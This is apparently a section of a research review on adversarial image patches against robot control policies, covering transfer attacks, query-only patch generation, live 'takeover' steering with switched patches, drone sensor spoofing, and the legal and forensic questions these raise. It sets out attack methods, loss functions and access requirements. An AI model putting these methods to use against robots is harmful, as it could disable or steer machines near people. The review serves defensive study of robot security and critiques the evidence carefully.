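### Simple filters did not stop the patch

Wang and colleagues tried four standard ways of cleaning up an image before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Bit-depth reduction rounds the colours to fewer levels. A median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, up to 9 by 9 pixels in their tests. The fourth method adds random noise meant to mask the calculated pattern. They tested each method at several strengths and concluded that the attack gets past most of these defences.

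This is to be expected, because the filters are better suited to faint perturbations than to patches. A patch has strong colours and is dozens of pixels wide, so a small blur leaves much of its pattern intact. A stronger filter would remove more of the patch but also more of what the robot needs to see. An attacker who knows which filter a robot uses can also account for it when searching for an effective patch. None of the four filters comes with a certificate, and providing one would require a different kind of defence.

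Wang and colleagues noticed that some of the calculated patches look like the joints of a robot arm. They suspect that the model misidentifies the patch as part of the robot, because its training images show only a few kinds of arm from a few viewpoints. They therefore suggest, but did not test, training with several robots in view and checking whether the joint positions an image seems to show are physically possible.

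### Measuring how wrong the movements were

The failure rate is the share of trials in which the robot doesn't complete its task within the time limit. Because this doesn't show how the robot moved, Wang and colleagues also use the normalised action discrepancy, which compares the error in a movement with the largest possible error.

Suppose a control number can range from −1 to 1, the correct value is 0.2, and under attack the model outputs −0.4. The error is 0.6 and the largest possible error is 1.2 (the distance from 0.2 to −1), so the discrepancy is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. If the attack affects several control numbers, the measure is the average of their discrepancies.

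The discrepancy can distinguish between attacks with the same failure rate. With patches from simulated recordings, the largest-deviation attack on the forward-and-back axis and the ordinary classifier attack both caused failures 99.8% of the time, but their discrepancies were 21.0% and 14.1%, respectively. Even the smaller error made the robot fail almost every time, probably because errors from one step carry over to the next.

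It is unclear how much of the 21.0% discrepancy the patch caused, because the model doesn't exactly reproduce the recorded movements even without an attack, and Wang and colleagues don't report the discrepancy for that case. The measure also ignores the robot's surroundings, so an error of 0.5 towards a person's hand scores the same as an equal error away from it.

### A failed task is not an injury

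The failure rate counts an arm that hangs motionless above the table until time runs out the same as one that sweeps a glass onto the floor. The chosen-movement attack reached 100% failures by directing the hand to stay where it was, which may be among the safest things an attacked robot could do. Wang and colleagues did see erratic movements on the real arm and warn that these could endanger people, but they report no distances, speeds or forces.

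A robot can complete a task unsafely even without an attack. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 18 unattacked policies on the same four groups of LIBERO tasks. They counted a trial as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the robot moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, or it tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees when the task didn't require tilting.

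OpenVLA completed 69.4% of these trials and stayed within the safety limits in 77.4%. In 10.8% of all trials, or about one in six of its successes, it completed the task but broke a limit. These figures imply that it broke no limit in about three-fifths of its failures. They are not injury rates, because the simulated scenes contain no people, some of the limits are strict, and Fan and colleagues warn that the simulator may measure contact forces inaccurately.

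Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, found a similar pattern in simulated scenes with added hazards, such as hot cookware. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded safely in 42% of trials, succeeded unsafely in 6%, failed safely in 37% and failed unsafely in 15%. When Lyu and colleagues gradually degraded the camera images, the measured risk rose before the success rate collapsed. A weak attack might therefore make a robot more dangerous while it still completes many of its tasks, and a test that records only success would miss this.

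### Attacks that aim at a safety violation

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, criticise earlier research for treating any malfunction as a safety problem. They count an attack as successful only if the robot breaks a safety limit. They base their limits on ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification for robots that work alongside people, and distinguish three levels of violation:

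- **Critical:** a robot holding a dangerous tool, such as a knife, comes too close to a person.
- **Dangerous:** the arm or the object it carries moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go too early, for instance while handing over hot tea.
- **Risky:** the robot touches an object it should avoid, with no person nearby.

They built nine simulated scenarios, three for each level, and attacked two policies, Baku and ACT. Both have between 10 and 100 million parameters, far fewer than OpenVLA. The attack alters the whole camera image instead of adding a patch, and it calculates a new perturbation for each image.

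The movement that brings a knife closer to a person depends on where the arm is, so the attacker can't choose one wrong movement in advance. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the "attack leader", which takes the current image and selects a harmful change to the next movement. A standard search then finds a perturbation that makes the policy produce the changed movement. They trained a separate leader for each scenario on about 240 example runs, and they acknowledge that it works poorly on tasks outside its training data.

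The table shows the share of 20 test runs in which the attack caused a violation, followed by the share of its normal successes that the policy lost.

| Scenario | Level | Baku: violations / successes lost | ACT: violations / successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut an apple with a knife | Critical | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Open canned food | Critical | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 0.55 |
| Open a box with scissors | Critical | 1.0 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
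| Place a cup on a plate | Dangerous | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 |
| Put a fork near a plate | Dangerous | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.65 |
| Put an apple on a plate | Dangerous | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 1.0 |
| Put a sponge in the sink | Risky | 0.8 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Pour wine into a cup | Risky | 0.3 / 0.25 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Take coffee | Risky | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 1.0 |

The attack did not always cause the most danger where it caused the most failures. ACT never succeeded at placing a cup on a plate under attack, but only a fifth of those runs included a violation. Every run included a violation when Baku had to open a box with scissors, even though the policy kept 40% of its normal successes.

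Huang and colleagues give average violation rates of 52% for critical, 67% for dangerous and 50% for risky scenarios, but their table gives about 72%, 52% and 50%. The overall average is similar either way, at 56% or 58%, but the table doesn't support the claim that dangerous violations were the easiest to cause. It also has no violation rates for the unattacked policies, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack. One comparison provides a partial control. Pushing the robot's movements in random directions caused violations in 10% of runs, pushing them in a fixed direction towards the person caused violations in 30%, and the attack leader caused them in 50%.

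The attack on ACT succeeded more often when the attacker knew the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues succeeded in 50% of runs when they calculated the perturbations using ACT's own parameters, compared with 10% when they used a substitute model.

They also tried the apple-cutting task on a real UR3 arm holding a knife. In four of ten trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. They had applied the attack to recorded runs and then replayed the resulting movements on the arm, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could do this while the arm is moving and the camera images are changing.

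ISO/TS 15066 also describes protections that could interrupt such a movement, including a sensor that stops the robot when someone enters its workspace. If that sensor is independent of the attacked camera, it can stop the arm even when the policy outputs commands to keep moving.

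## Attackers who know less about the robot

Wang and colleagues needed OpenVLA's parameters and recordings of the robot at work to calculate their patches, and the patches were conspicuous. A company that runs its policy on its own servers can keep the parameters secret, and a visitor to a workshop may see only a few seconds of a task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 each remove some of these requirements, but none removes them all.

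### Calculating on one model, attacking another

In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), Lu, Yu and colleagues computed patches on OpenVLA and tested them on other models without using those models' parameters or training data. They presented the work in 2026 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference.

Their attack targets the features that a model's image encoder passes on to the rest of the network. Lu and colleagues gave two models the same images and found that multiplying one model's features by a single fixed matrix reproduced about 65% of the variation in the other's. They write this as f_t(x) = f_s(x)·A + e(x), where f_s and f_t are the features of the substitute and the target model for image x, A is the matrix and e is whatever the matrix fails to reproduce. If a patch shifts the substitute's features by Δz, the shift Δg in the target's features satisfies

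‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector and ε is the most that e can change when the patch appears. An attacker who shifts the substitute's features far enough must therefore shift the target's too, unless σ_min(A) is zero. Lu and colleagues give no value for σ_min(A) or ε, and a shift in features need not produce a wrong movement. The inequality makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

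The search pushes the features of the patched image away from those of the clean one, with three refinements. The first adds faint noise that counteracts the patch during the search, so that the search favours patterns that are hard to cancel. The second shifts the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image when processing a word) from the relevant objects to the patch. The third makes the patch's features resemble words such as "put" and "left" and differ from the actual instruction. In one set of tests, removing any one refinement raised the robot's success rate under attack from 61.5% to at most 63.5%, a difference that could be chance over 400 runs. Removing the push on the features raised it to 85.75%, so most of the attack's effect comes from that push.

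The table shows success rates in the LIBERO simulator, with 100 runs in each of the four task groups. The patch covered 5% of the image. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, differs from OpenVLA in architecture, training data and how it produces movements.

| Target model | No patch | Patch from simulated recordings | Patch from real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all task groups | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
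| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate version for each group | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The large drops are all on OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on OpenVLA. On π0 the patch lowered the success rate by 6 to 8.5 percentage points. Lu and colleagues didn't try a random patch in these transfer tests, so it is unclear how much of that drop any unfamiliar square would have caused. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind for π0-FAST, a variant of π0. Its success rate was 85.5% with nothing added, 79.2% with an ordinary picture in view and 74% with a patch made by Lu and colleagues' method. An ordinary picture was therefore enough to cause about half of this small drop.

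Lu and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a real robot, running three tasks three times each with the patch in different positions. The robot failed in all nine runs. With so few runs, its true success rate under attack could still be as high as about a third, so the test shows that the attack can work outside the simulator but doesn't establish how often.

### A patch from the first moments of a task

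*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, published in a robotics journal in 2026, studies an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 camera images of a run and must then choose one patch for the rest. The attacker still needs information from inside the model. Keeping the model's parameters secret would therefore prevent this attack, unless a patch made using a different model also worked on this one, which the researchers didn't test.

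The program places the patch where the instruction's words attract the most attention in the latest image. It then adjusts the patch's colours to move the attention for each noun, such as "bowl", away from the object it names, and to bend the path of the robot's hand. To bend the path, the program finds which of 100 possible directions would bend the path so far most sharply, then searches for colours that steer the hand that way.

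The attack reduced OpenVLA's average success rate in the simulator to 19% with 30 images and 41% with 10. Wang and colleagues' largest-deviation attack, limited to the same images, left it at 41% with 30 images and 76% with 10.

These simulated figures lack a baseline, so the size of the drop in success rate is unknown. On long tasks, the robot succeeded in 88% of runs with the largest-deviation patch made from 10 images, but Lu and colleagues list a success rate of 53.7% for OpenVLA on those tasks with no patch. The patch is unlikely to have improved the robot's performance, so the studies probably differ in their set-up or in which runs they count.

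The test on a real arm does have a baseline, and its results are the strongest physical evidence among these studies. The researchers printed an 18-centimetre square patch, mounted it on a stand facing the overhead camera, and ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. These drops are far larger than chance could explain.

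But there was no random patch for comparison here either, and it is hard to guess how much one would have lowered performance. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by less than five points. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, found a much larger effect on long tasks, where a random patch lowered its success rate from 54.2% to 24.2%.

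Calculating a patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics card. At 20 steps a second, the longest simulated run lasts 26 seconds, so the task would be over before the patch was ready. The attack is more realistic against a robot that repeats the same job, because the attacker can watch one round and disrupt the next.

### An ordinary-looking picture, found by trial and error

Han and colleagues wanted a patch that a person would take for a normal picture. Their program, DURA, uses an image generator that removes noise step by step, much as a diffusion policy does, but produces a picture instead of a movement sequence. DURA adds noise to an ordinary picture and lets the generator remove it. After each step, it adjusts the unfinished picture to bring the robot's output closer to a movement the attacker chose, such as standing still. It also pulls the picture back towards the version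 the generator would have produced without these adjustments.

If the attacker has the policy's parameters, the gradient gives the direction of each nudge. DURA also has a version that needs only the policy's outputs. It makes K random variations of the unfinished picture, inserts them into recorded scenes, submits these to the policy and measures how far each output is from the chosen movement. Up to a constant factor, it then estimates the gradient as

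g = (1/K) · Σ_k (L_k − b) · ε_k

where ε_k is the k-th random variation, L_k is the error it led to and b is a reference value, such as the average error. Variations that led to large errors dominate the sum, and the program moves the picture the opposite way.

Han and colleagues used 2,048 variations for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 queries per patch. At ten queries a second, this would take almost six hours. The attacker has to feed the policy their own images, so a bystander who can only watch the robot can't carry out this attack. Someone who buys the same robot or has an account with the service that runs its policy might be able to. Such a service could look for customers who submit huge numbers of nearly identical images, though the researchers didn't test that defence.

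In the simulator, OpenVLA's success rate was 76.5% without a patch and 60.5% with an ordinary picture in view. The output-only attack lowered it to 14% with patches calculated on the versions trained for LIBERO, and to 20.7% with patches calculated on the original OpenVLA. An attack with full access to the parameters lowered it to zero. On π0-FAST, even the output-only attack made every run fail.

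The ordinary picture caused more of the damage on long tasks. It alone reduced OpenVLA's success rate on those tasks from 53.7% to 33%, and the output-only patches reduced it to 20% or 26%, depending on which model the researchers queried.

Heavy JPEG compression barely helped. At the strongest setting, OpenVLA still failed in 90% of runs and π0-FAST failed in all of them. The level of access used in this version of the attack was not specified. Wang and colleagues found similar results for simple filters.

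The evidence that DURA's patches look natural comes from six automatic measures of image quality, on which they came closer to the unpatched scene than earlier patches did. Han and colleagues didn't ask people whether they would notice the patch, and a picture that looks normal by itself can still look out of place on a factory table.

They also printed a patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. They don't report the number of trials or whether the patch came from the output-only version.

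### A patch placed under an object

The attacks so far position the patch mainly to keep it in view. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, the attacker puts a flat 25-centimetre square under an object that the robot has to handle. The researchers calculated the pattern for both the fixed camera and the camera on the robot's wrist, accounting for perspective and objects that hide part of the square. This addresses the weakness of flat patches that Lee and colleagues had pointed out.

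The team needed the parameters of only one policy, FastWAM, a world action model that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. They searched for a pattern that makes the network's internal values just before the movement output as different as possible from their values for the clean image. Because the search doesn't prescribe a particular wrong movement, one pattern can serve tasks that need different movements.

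The researchers then used the same pattern on four other policies. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are also world action models, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLAs. The table gives success rates over 400 simulated runs for each policy and condition. The attack on the world action models had two similar versions, and the table uses the one that transferred better.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Calculated patch |
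|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for the calculation) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

The random patch caused between a tenth and a quarter of the loss on the four target policies, and the calculated pattern caused the rest. This makes the table better evidence of transfer between unrelated models than Lu and colleagues' result for π0. Only on FastWAM itself did the random patch cause more than half of the loss.

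The researchers also used FastWAM to compute a new patch of the kind Lu and colleagues had used, and placed it under the objects. It cut π0's success rate to 49%, compared with 86% or 83.5% in the original tests, so π0 is not generally resistant to transferred patches. The source model, the patch's position and its size all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which of these explains the lower success rate.

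The attack depends heavily on where the pattern is placed. With the same calculated pattern in three fixed places on the table, unrelated to the objects, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 78% to 87% of the time, much as it did with a random patch under the object. An attacker therefore has to know which object the robot will handle and where it will be, which is easy at a workstation with a fixed layout and much harder in a kitchen.

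Moving the patch may also let the attacker choose which part of a task fails. The researchers tested six tasks in which the robot handles two objects, with the patch under the second. The robot completed the task in only 7 of 300 runs, and in 90% of the failures it had handled the first object correctly. This fits the claim, but a robot that fails late in a task will usually have finished the first part anyway. A stricter test would put the patch under the first object and check whether the robot still handles the second.

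The team reports that printed versions disrupted a real robot too, but the main text gives no success rates for that experiment.

### After the patch has gone

When the Franka arm froze, nothing on the table changed, so the robot could carry on once the patch was gone. Wu and colleagues measured how often a robot recovers after the patch has made it move incorrectly rather than freeze.

They attacked OpenVLA-OFT in the simulator with a digitally inserted patch and saved the exact simulation state at several moments. From each saved state, they removed the patch and let the unchanged policy continue with clean images for the time it had left. They counted time from when the patch began to change the policy's output clearly more than a random patch would.

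For comparison, they repeated this with a random patch, and with errors added directly to the robot's movements. These errors were as large as those the attack caused and pointed in a fixed direction throughout the run. The table shows how often the robot then completed the long tasks.

| Patch removed | After calculated patch | After equally large errors in a fixed direction | After random patch |
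|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 seconds later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

The robot completed all of these runs when undisturbed, but recovered in little more than a third of them after two seconds of attack. Equally large errors did far less harm, even when they kept pushing in the same direction. The robot's recovery rate was 50.7 percentage points higher with these fixed-direction errors than with the attack (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). In another group of tasks, it recovered in 39.3% of runs after two seconds of attack, compared with 85.4% for fixed-direction errors.

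Wu and colleagues can't explain why the attack's errors are so much worse. They did find that none of the failures was an irreversible accident, since no object left the workspace and every failed run ran out of time. Some of these robots might have finished with more time.

A person would have to notice the robot behaving oddly, connect this with a picture on the table and take the picture away. Two seconds is very little time for that, and the count starts when the policy's output changes, which may be before anyone can see a difference. It therefore makes more sense to stop the robot before removing the patch, then put the objects back and start the task again, instead of letting the robot continue. Wu and colleagues tested only a policy that resumes by itself, so their results don't measure how well a person would do by stopping the robot or taking over the controls.

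Automatic help also worked better when it started sooner. The team trained an addition to the policy on situations that attacks had produced and switched it on while a new patch was still in view. On long tasks, it raised the success rate from 7.7% to 47.4% when it started 0.4 seconds after the attack took effect, but only to 20.5% when it started after 2 seconds. Ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked images labeled with the correct movements to the training data, did about as well, with 48.7% and 21.8%. These rates come from only 26 starting situations, which the team had selected as ones from which the robot could recover if the patch disappeared.

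### Disturbing the camera or microphone itself

Someone who interferes with the sensor hardware needs no knowledge of the policy. *Phantom Menace*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examines six ways of disturbing a robot's camera and two ways of disturbing its microphone, first in simulation and then on real robots. Camera interference can wash out the picture, blur it or cover it with coloured stripes. Microphone interference can drown out the owner's instruction or add a command that nobody in the room gave. The damage depended on the task and the model.

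The paper's defence, adversarial training with simulated disturbances, made the models more robust while preserving their performance on undisturbed input. Such training prepares a policy for the disturbances it includes but gives no formal guarantee against others. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the protection may not extend to patches. Training on images with altered colours and brightness left recovery under their patch at 7.7%, the same as with no defence.

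### How much each attacker needed

*When Robots Obey the Patch* and the study of patches present from the start of a task both passed peer review. The other three patch studies are preprints, each reporting one group's results. *One Patch, Many Policies* shares two authors with *When Robots Obey the Patch*, so it isn't fully independent evidence that patches transfer.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Test on a real arm | Effect in simulation |
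|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Parameters of another public model | 9 runs, all failed | Success 98% → 6% on a close relative, 92% → 86% on π0 |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | Information from inside the model and the first 10 to 40 images | Success 72% → 12% and 58% → 8%, 50 runs each | Success 19% with 30 images, no baseline given |
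| Han and colleagues, output-only version | About 200,000 answers from the policy | One task, version and number of runs not given | Success 76.5% → 14% on OpenVLA |
| *One Patch, Many Policies* | Parameters of another policy and the object's position | Disruption reported, no rates in the main text | Success 93–99% → 26–50% on four policies |
| Wu and colleagues | Not studied, used an existing attack | None | 36% recovery after 2 seconds of attack, 96% after a random patch |

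## From making a robot fail to steering it

Most of the patches described so far make a robot fail at its task or stop moving. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (June 2026), Yin, Chai and colleagues used patches to drive robots to places an attacker had chosen. The robot's diffusion policy keeps running during the attack, and the attacker sends nothing to the motors.

### Four patches and a keyboard

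The attacker prepares four patches, one each to push the robot forward, backward, left and right. During the attack, they watch the robot and hold down a key, and a program lays the matching patch over a fixed part of every camera image before the policy receives it. When they release the key, the policy receives clean images again and goes back to its own task.

To calculate a patch, the attacker searches for the pixel changes that minimise

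L = −s · E_o [ (1/H) Σ_t a_t(o, δ) ]

where δ is the patch, o is a recorded image, and a_t is the t-th of the H movements the policy outputs, measured along one axis. The sign s is +1 or −1 for the two directions on that axis, and E_o is the average over the recorded images. For the "right" patch, minimising L makes the robot's average movement go as far to the right as possible. The attacker doesn't have to specify a path or a goal. The search draws on 1,000 images from the training demonstrations, so one patch has to work in many situations.

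This search works backwards through the denoising chain, which took Chen and colleagues about 70 seconds per image. Yin and colleagues shortened the chain and computed each patch in advance, which took about ten minutes per patch on one graphics card. The push was about as strong with 20 denoising steps in the search as with 3. This fits the earlier finding that denoising doesn't filter out a false image.

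### Why the operator has to keep watching

A patch never pushes in exactly one direction. Suppose the "right" patch also moves the robot one centimetre forward for every ten centimetres to the right. After two metres, the robot is 20 centimetres too far forward, and the error keeps growing until the patch changes. A person who notices the robot veering can briefly switch to the "backward" patch, then return to the "right" one.

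Yin and colleagues measured this drift on PushT, a simulated block-pushing task. They ran ten pairs of trials for each direction, either keeping one patch in place for 150 steps or letting a person switch between the four patches. The drift grew quickly with a fixed patch, but with live switching it stayed small in all four directions, and the difference was statistically significant in each (p < 0.02).

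An attacker who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need this feedback, because drift helps them. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a patch for this purpose that stays the same across all tasks, scenes and runs. It targets VLAs that use flow matching, a relative of diffusion that also turns random noise into movements.

### Forty goals out of forty

The team ran the takeover on three simulated tasks and one real robot. The simulated tasks were PushT, delivering a package to a landing pad by drone, and navigating a robot through furnished rooms. The real robot was an iRobot Create 3, a wheeled base that drove along a corridor using one forward-facing camera. Without an attack, the policies completed their normal tasks in all 60 trials.

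Four researchers acted as attackers, each making ten attempts per task. Their screens showed a goal different from the policy's. The second column of the table gives the share of test images in which a patch pushed the movement in the intended direction, across three ways of generating movements from noise.

| Task | Push in the intended direction | Goals reached, usual targeted attack | Goals reached, live switching |
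|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, simulated | 99% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Drone delivery, simulated | 99.5–100% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Indoor navigation, simulated | 66–70% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Corridor, real robot | 75–97% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

In the indoor simulation, the patches pushed the wrong way in about three images out of ten (a quarter, according to the team's breakdown by direction), compared with about half for random patches. The operators still reached every goal by correcting for these errors, so an unreliable patch is usable when someone is there to correct it. With 40 successes in 40 trials, the true success rate for a task could still be as low as about 93%. The operators were researchers, so the trials don't show how quickly an outsider would learn to do this.

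The zeros for the usual targeted attack are weaker evidence than they look. For it, the team moved the goal in a recorded scene, let the policy respond, and searched for one fixed patch that would produce the same movements in the original scene. But the policy had learned only one goal. On PushT, it failed all 40 trials with a moved goal even without a patch, and its movements were nearly the same wherever the goal was. The patch was therefore designed to reproduce movements that were already wrong for the moved goal.

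A fixed patch can do better when the attacker has good movements to copy. ETH Robotics Club's *Adversarial Visual Patches on Generalist Robot Policies* describes a patch calculated to reproduce the movements of a competent, unattacked policy. The club reports that the patch made an arm controlled by GR00T N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, go to a different object from the one named in the instruction. *TRAP*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a patch attack on VLAs that write out their reasoning before they move. Its example is a robot that hands a person a knife instead of an apple. An attacker who only wants the robot to choose one wrong object may therefore not need to steer it. Live switching lets the attacker choose the robot's route, including to places that no demonstration covered.

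The takeover happened under favourable conditions. The attackers had white-box access and inserted the patches digitally. Each patch covered 25% of the image and could change a pixel by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the full scale, which is easy to see. All the goals lay on a flat plane, so four directions were enough. The attackers didn't try to steer a robot arm, which also has to move up and down, rotate its hand and open its gripper.

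The real robot also had a laser scanner, separate from the policy, that could trigger an emergency stop. The patches gave no control over this scanner. The corridor trials show that an attacker can choose the robot's route, but not that the attacker could drive it into a person.

### Smaller and fainter patches

On PushT, Yin and colleagues also tested smaller patches. The average push is in pixels, on a work surface 512 pixels wide.

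| Share of image | Push in the intended direction | Average push | Could an operator steer? | Could they place the block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 79% | 37 | No | No |
| 11% | 94% | 93 | Yes | With difficulty |
| 25% | 98% | 146 | Yes | Yes |

The smallest patch usually pushed the robot in the intended direction, but too weakly to steer it. The printed and simulated patches in earlier studies covered about 4% or 5% of the image, which was often enough to make a robot fail. On this evidence, steering a robot takes a much larger patch than making it fail.

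A patch's effect also depends on its position and strength. A "right" patch covering 11% of the image pushed by about 97 pixels when placed at the centre of the picture, but by only 6 when placed in the top-left corner. When the team limited the change to 16/255 per pixel, the full-size patch pushed by 13 pixels instead of 146. That limit is still twice the usual one for perturbations people don't notice, so the experiments give little reason to expect a takeover that is invisible in the camera image.

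Steering a robot with printed patches would be even harder. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, the pattern and its position stayed fixed during each run, as they would for a sheet of paper under an object. Steering would require something that changes on command, such as a screen, and fills much of the camera's view. Yin and colleagues leave physical patches to future work.

### Would the attacker already control the motors?

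As with whole-image attacks, an intruder who can insert patches may also be able to command the motors, and would then have little reason to use patches. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), a paper on how US law might treat such attacks, similarly notes that attackers can get past a learned system without calculated image changes.

This objection applies to the team's corridor experiment. The policy ran on a separate workstation, so camera images travelled to it over a wireless link and driving commands had to travel back. An intruder who could alter the images on that link might well have been able to alter the commands too.

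The objection is weaker when a robot's motors have better protection than its cameras. If the motor controller accepts only commands cryptographically signed by the robot's main computer, an intruder without the secret key can't forge one. But if they can alter the camera images, the policy will calculate the movement they want and the main computer will sign the command.

A camera that is a separate part can provide such an opening. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a paper on faked photos and video, explains that nearly all modern imaging devices send pictures from the sensor to the main processor over a connection that an attacker can intercept. A small device in that connection can feed the processor false video, which it accepts as genuine. Adapters that can do this are sold openly. A dishonest supplier or repairer could fit one without touching the motors or their software.

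To take over the robot, the device would also have to add the patch to the live picture and receive the operator's key presses, which is harder than playing a fake video. Yin and colleagues didn't attempt this. The defence against such a device is for the sensor to sign each image. If the main processor signs them instead, it will give a false image a valid signature.

An intruder who controls both the camera and the motors may still prefer to attack through the camera. If they command the motors directly, a log may show movements that don't match the policy's output. Altering the images avoids this mismatch because the motors still follow the policy.

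### Steering drones from outside

Some attackers have steered machines through their sensors without breaking into anything. *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a vehicle's sensors as an "implicit control channel". Many drones estimate their movement from how the camera picture shifts. The researchers distorted this estimate on two consumer drones by manipulating what the camera filmed.

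Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, used two projectors against drones that measure distance with a pair of cameras. A point's distance is

z = f · b / (p_l − p_r)

where f is the focal length, b is the distance between the two cameras, and p_l and p_r are the point's horizontal positions in the left and right images. The larger the difference between these positions, the closer the point. Each projector shone mainly into one camera, and the software matched the two bright spots as if they were one object. That gave a false difference, and so a false distance.

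From 7 metres away, the researchers made a DJI drone detect a false obstacle half a metre in front of it. Obstacle avoidance on this drone overrides the pilot, so the attack could make the drone stop suddenly or drift away. The attack worked from up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. The researchers needed no access to the drone's hardware, software or camera images, but they demonstrated precise control of the drone's path only in simulation.

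*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each image and flies so that the box stays the same size. A calculated pattern on an umbrella makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer as if the person had walked away. Without inside knowledge of the software, the researchers drew three commercial drone models closer and showed that this could end in capture or a crash. The pattern never has to change, but it can only pull the drone closer.

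The same approach works on other sensors. In June 2012, a Texas team used false GPS signals to take over a civilian drone in mid-flight, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012). In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys explain that the signals made the drone's receiver report that the drone was rising, so the drone flew downward.

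These cases show that an attacker can sometimes steer a machine without access to its motors or image data, but they don't show that the same would work on a diffusion policy. Avoiding obstacles, following a person and holding a position are narrow functions with predictable responses, and an attacker can work out what false input will trigger them. These functions also give the attacker fewer movements to choose from than the four patches did.

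### Intended harm and a misleading record

Someone who puts a patch on a table may only want to stop the work, even if the robot then drops a hot pan. An attacker who steers the robot chooses where it goes, watches it get there and can stop steering at any moment. If the robot hits someone, the attacker can hardly claim that they didn't mean to move it there. Their legal position is also fairly clear if they broke into the robot's computer, because *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* concludes that tampering with a learned system through unauthorised access probably violates the main US anti-hacking law. Its conclusion is less certain for attackers who only place something in front of a sensor.

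Proving that there was an operator may be difficult. The attack leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, whereas poisoned training data leaves a backdoor that an investigator might find. The policy keeps producing smooth movements, and the motors carry them out. An investigator reading a log of movements and motor commands would therefore have reason to think that the policy drove the robot into someone by itself. The investigator would then suspect the maker of supplying a bad policy, or the owner of using the robot in the wrong place. Similarly, Yan, one of the DoubleStar researchers, told MSUToday (2022) that if someone hijacked a delivery drone with lights, the pilot would have "no idea why it's happening".

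Saved camera images would help. Images saved as the policy receives them will show the patch as a large square, while images saved before the attacker inserts the patch will look clean. An investigator could rerun the policy on the clean images and compare the result with what the robot did. Because a diffusion policy starts from random noise, they would need either the original noise or many repeated runs. The robot would also have to keep these records where an intruder couldn't edit them. Yin and colleagues tested neither logging nor automatic detection, though they suggest checking the camera stream for anomalies.

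*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* recommended in 2018 that developers build systems so that someone can investigate an attack afterwards, with suitable logs, alerts during an attack and a plan for responding. Saving images creates a privacy risk, because intruders could steal the stored footage of someone's home, and strangers have already accessed the cameras of some home robots.

Poor records can also work in the maker's favour. After an ordinary malfunction, a maker could claim that an attacker caused it and left no trace, and the owner would have no way to check. The maker usually decides what the robot records, and so largely determines whether anyone can settle such a dispute. Even good records may not show whose component was at fault. As *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* points out, a product may combine a model from academic researchers, open-source code and a commercial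 cloud service. When the paper appeared, courts had no industry standard for judging whether a developer had been careful enough.

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) argue that a company that fails to anticipate and address people tricking its AI is as irresponsible as one with inadequate security. On this view, to clear itself, a maker would have to show what it had done to stop someone from altering the camera images, even if it could prove that an attacker steered the robot.

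## Home robots whose cameras strangers could reach

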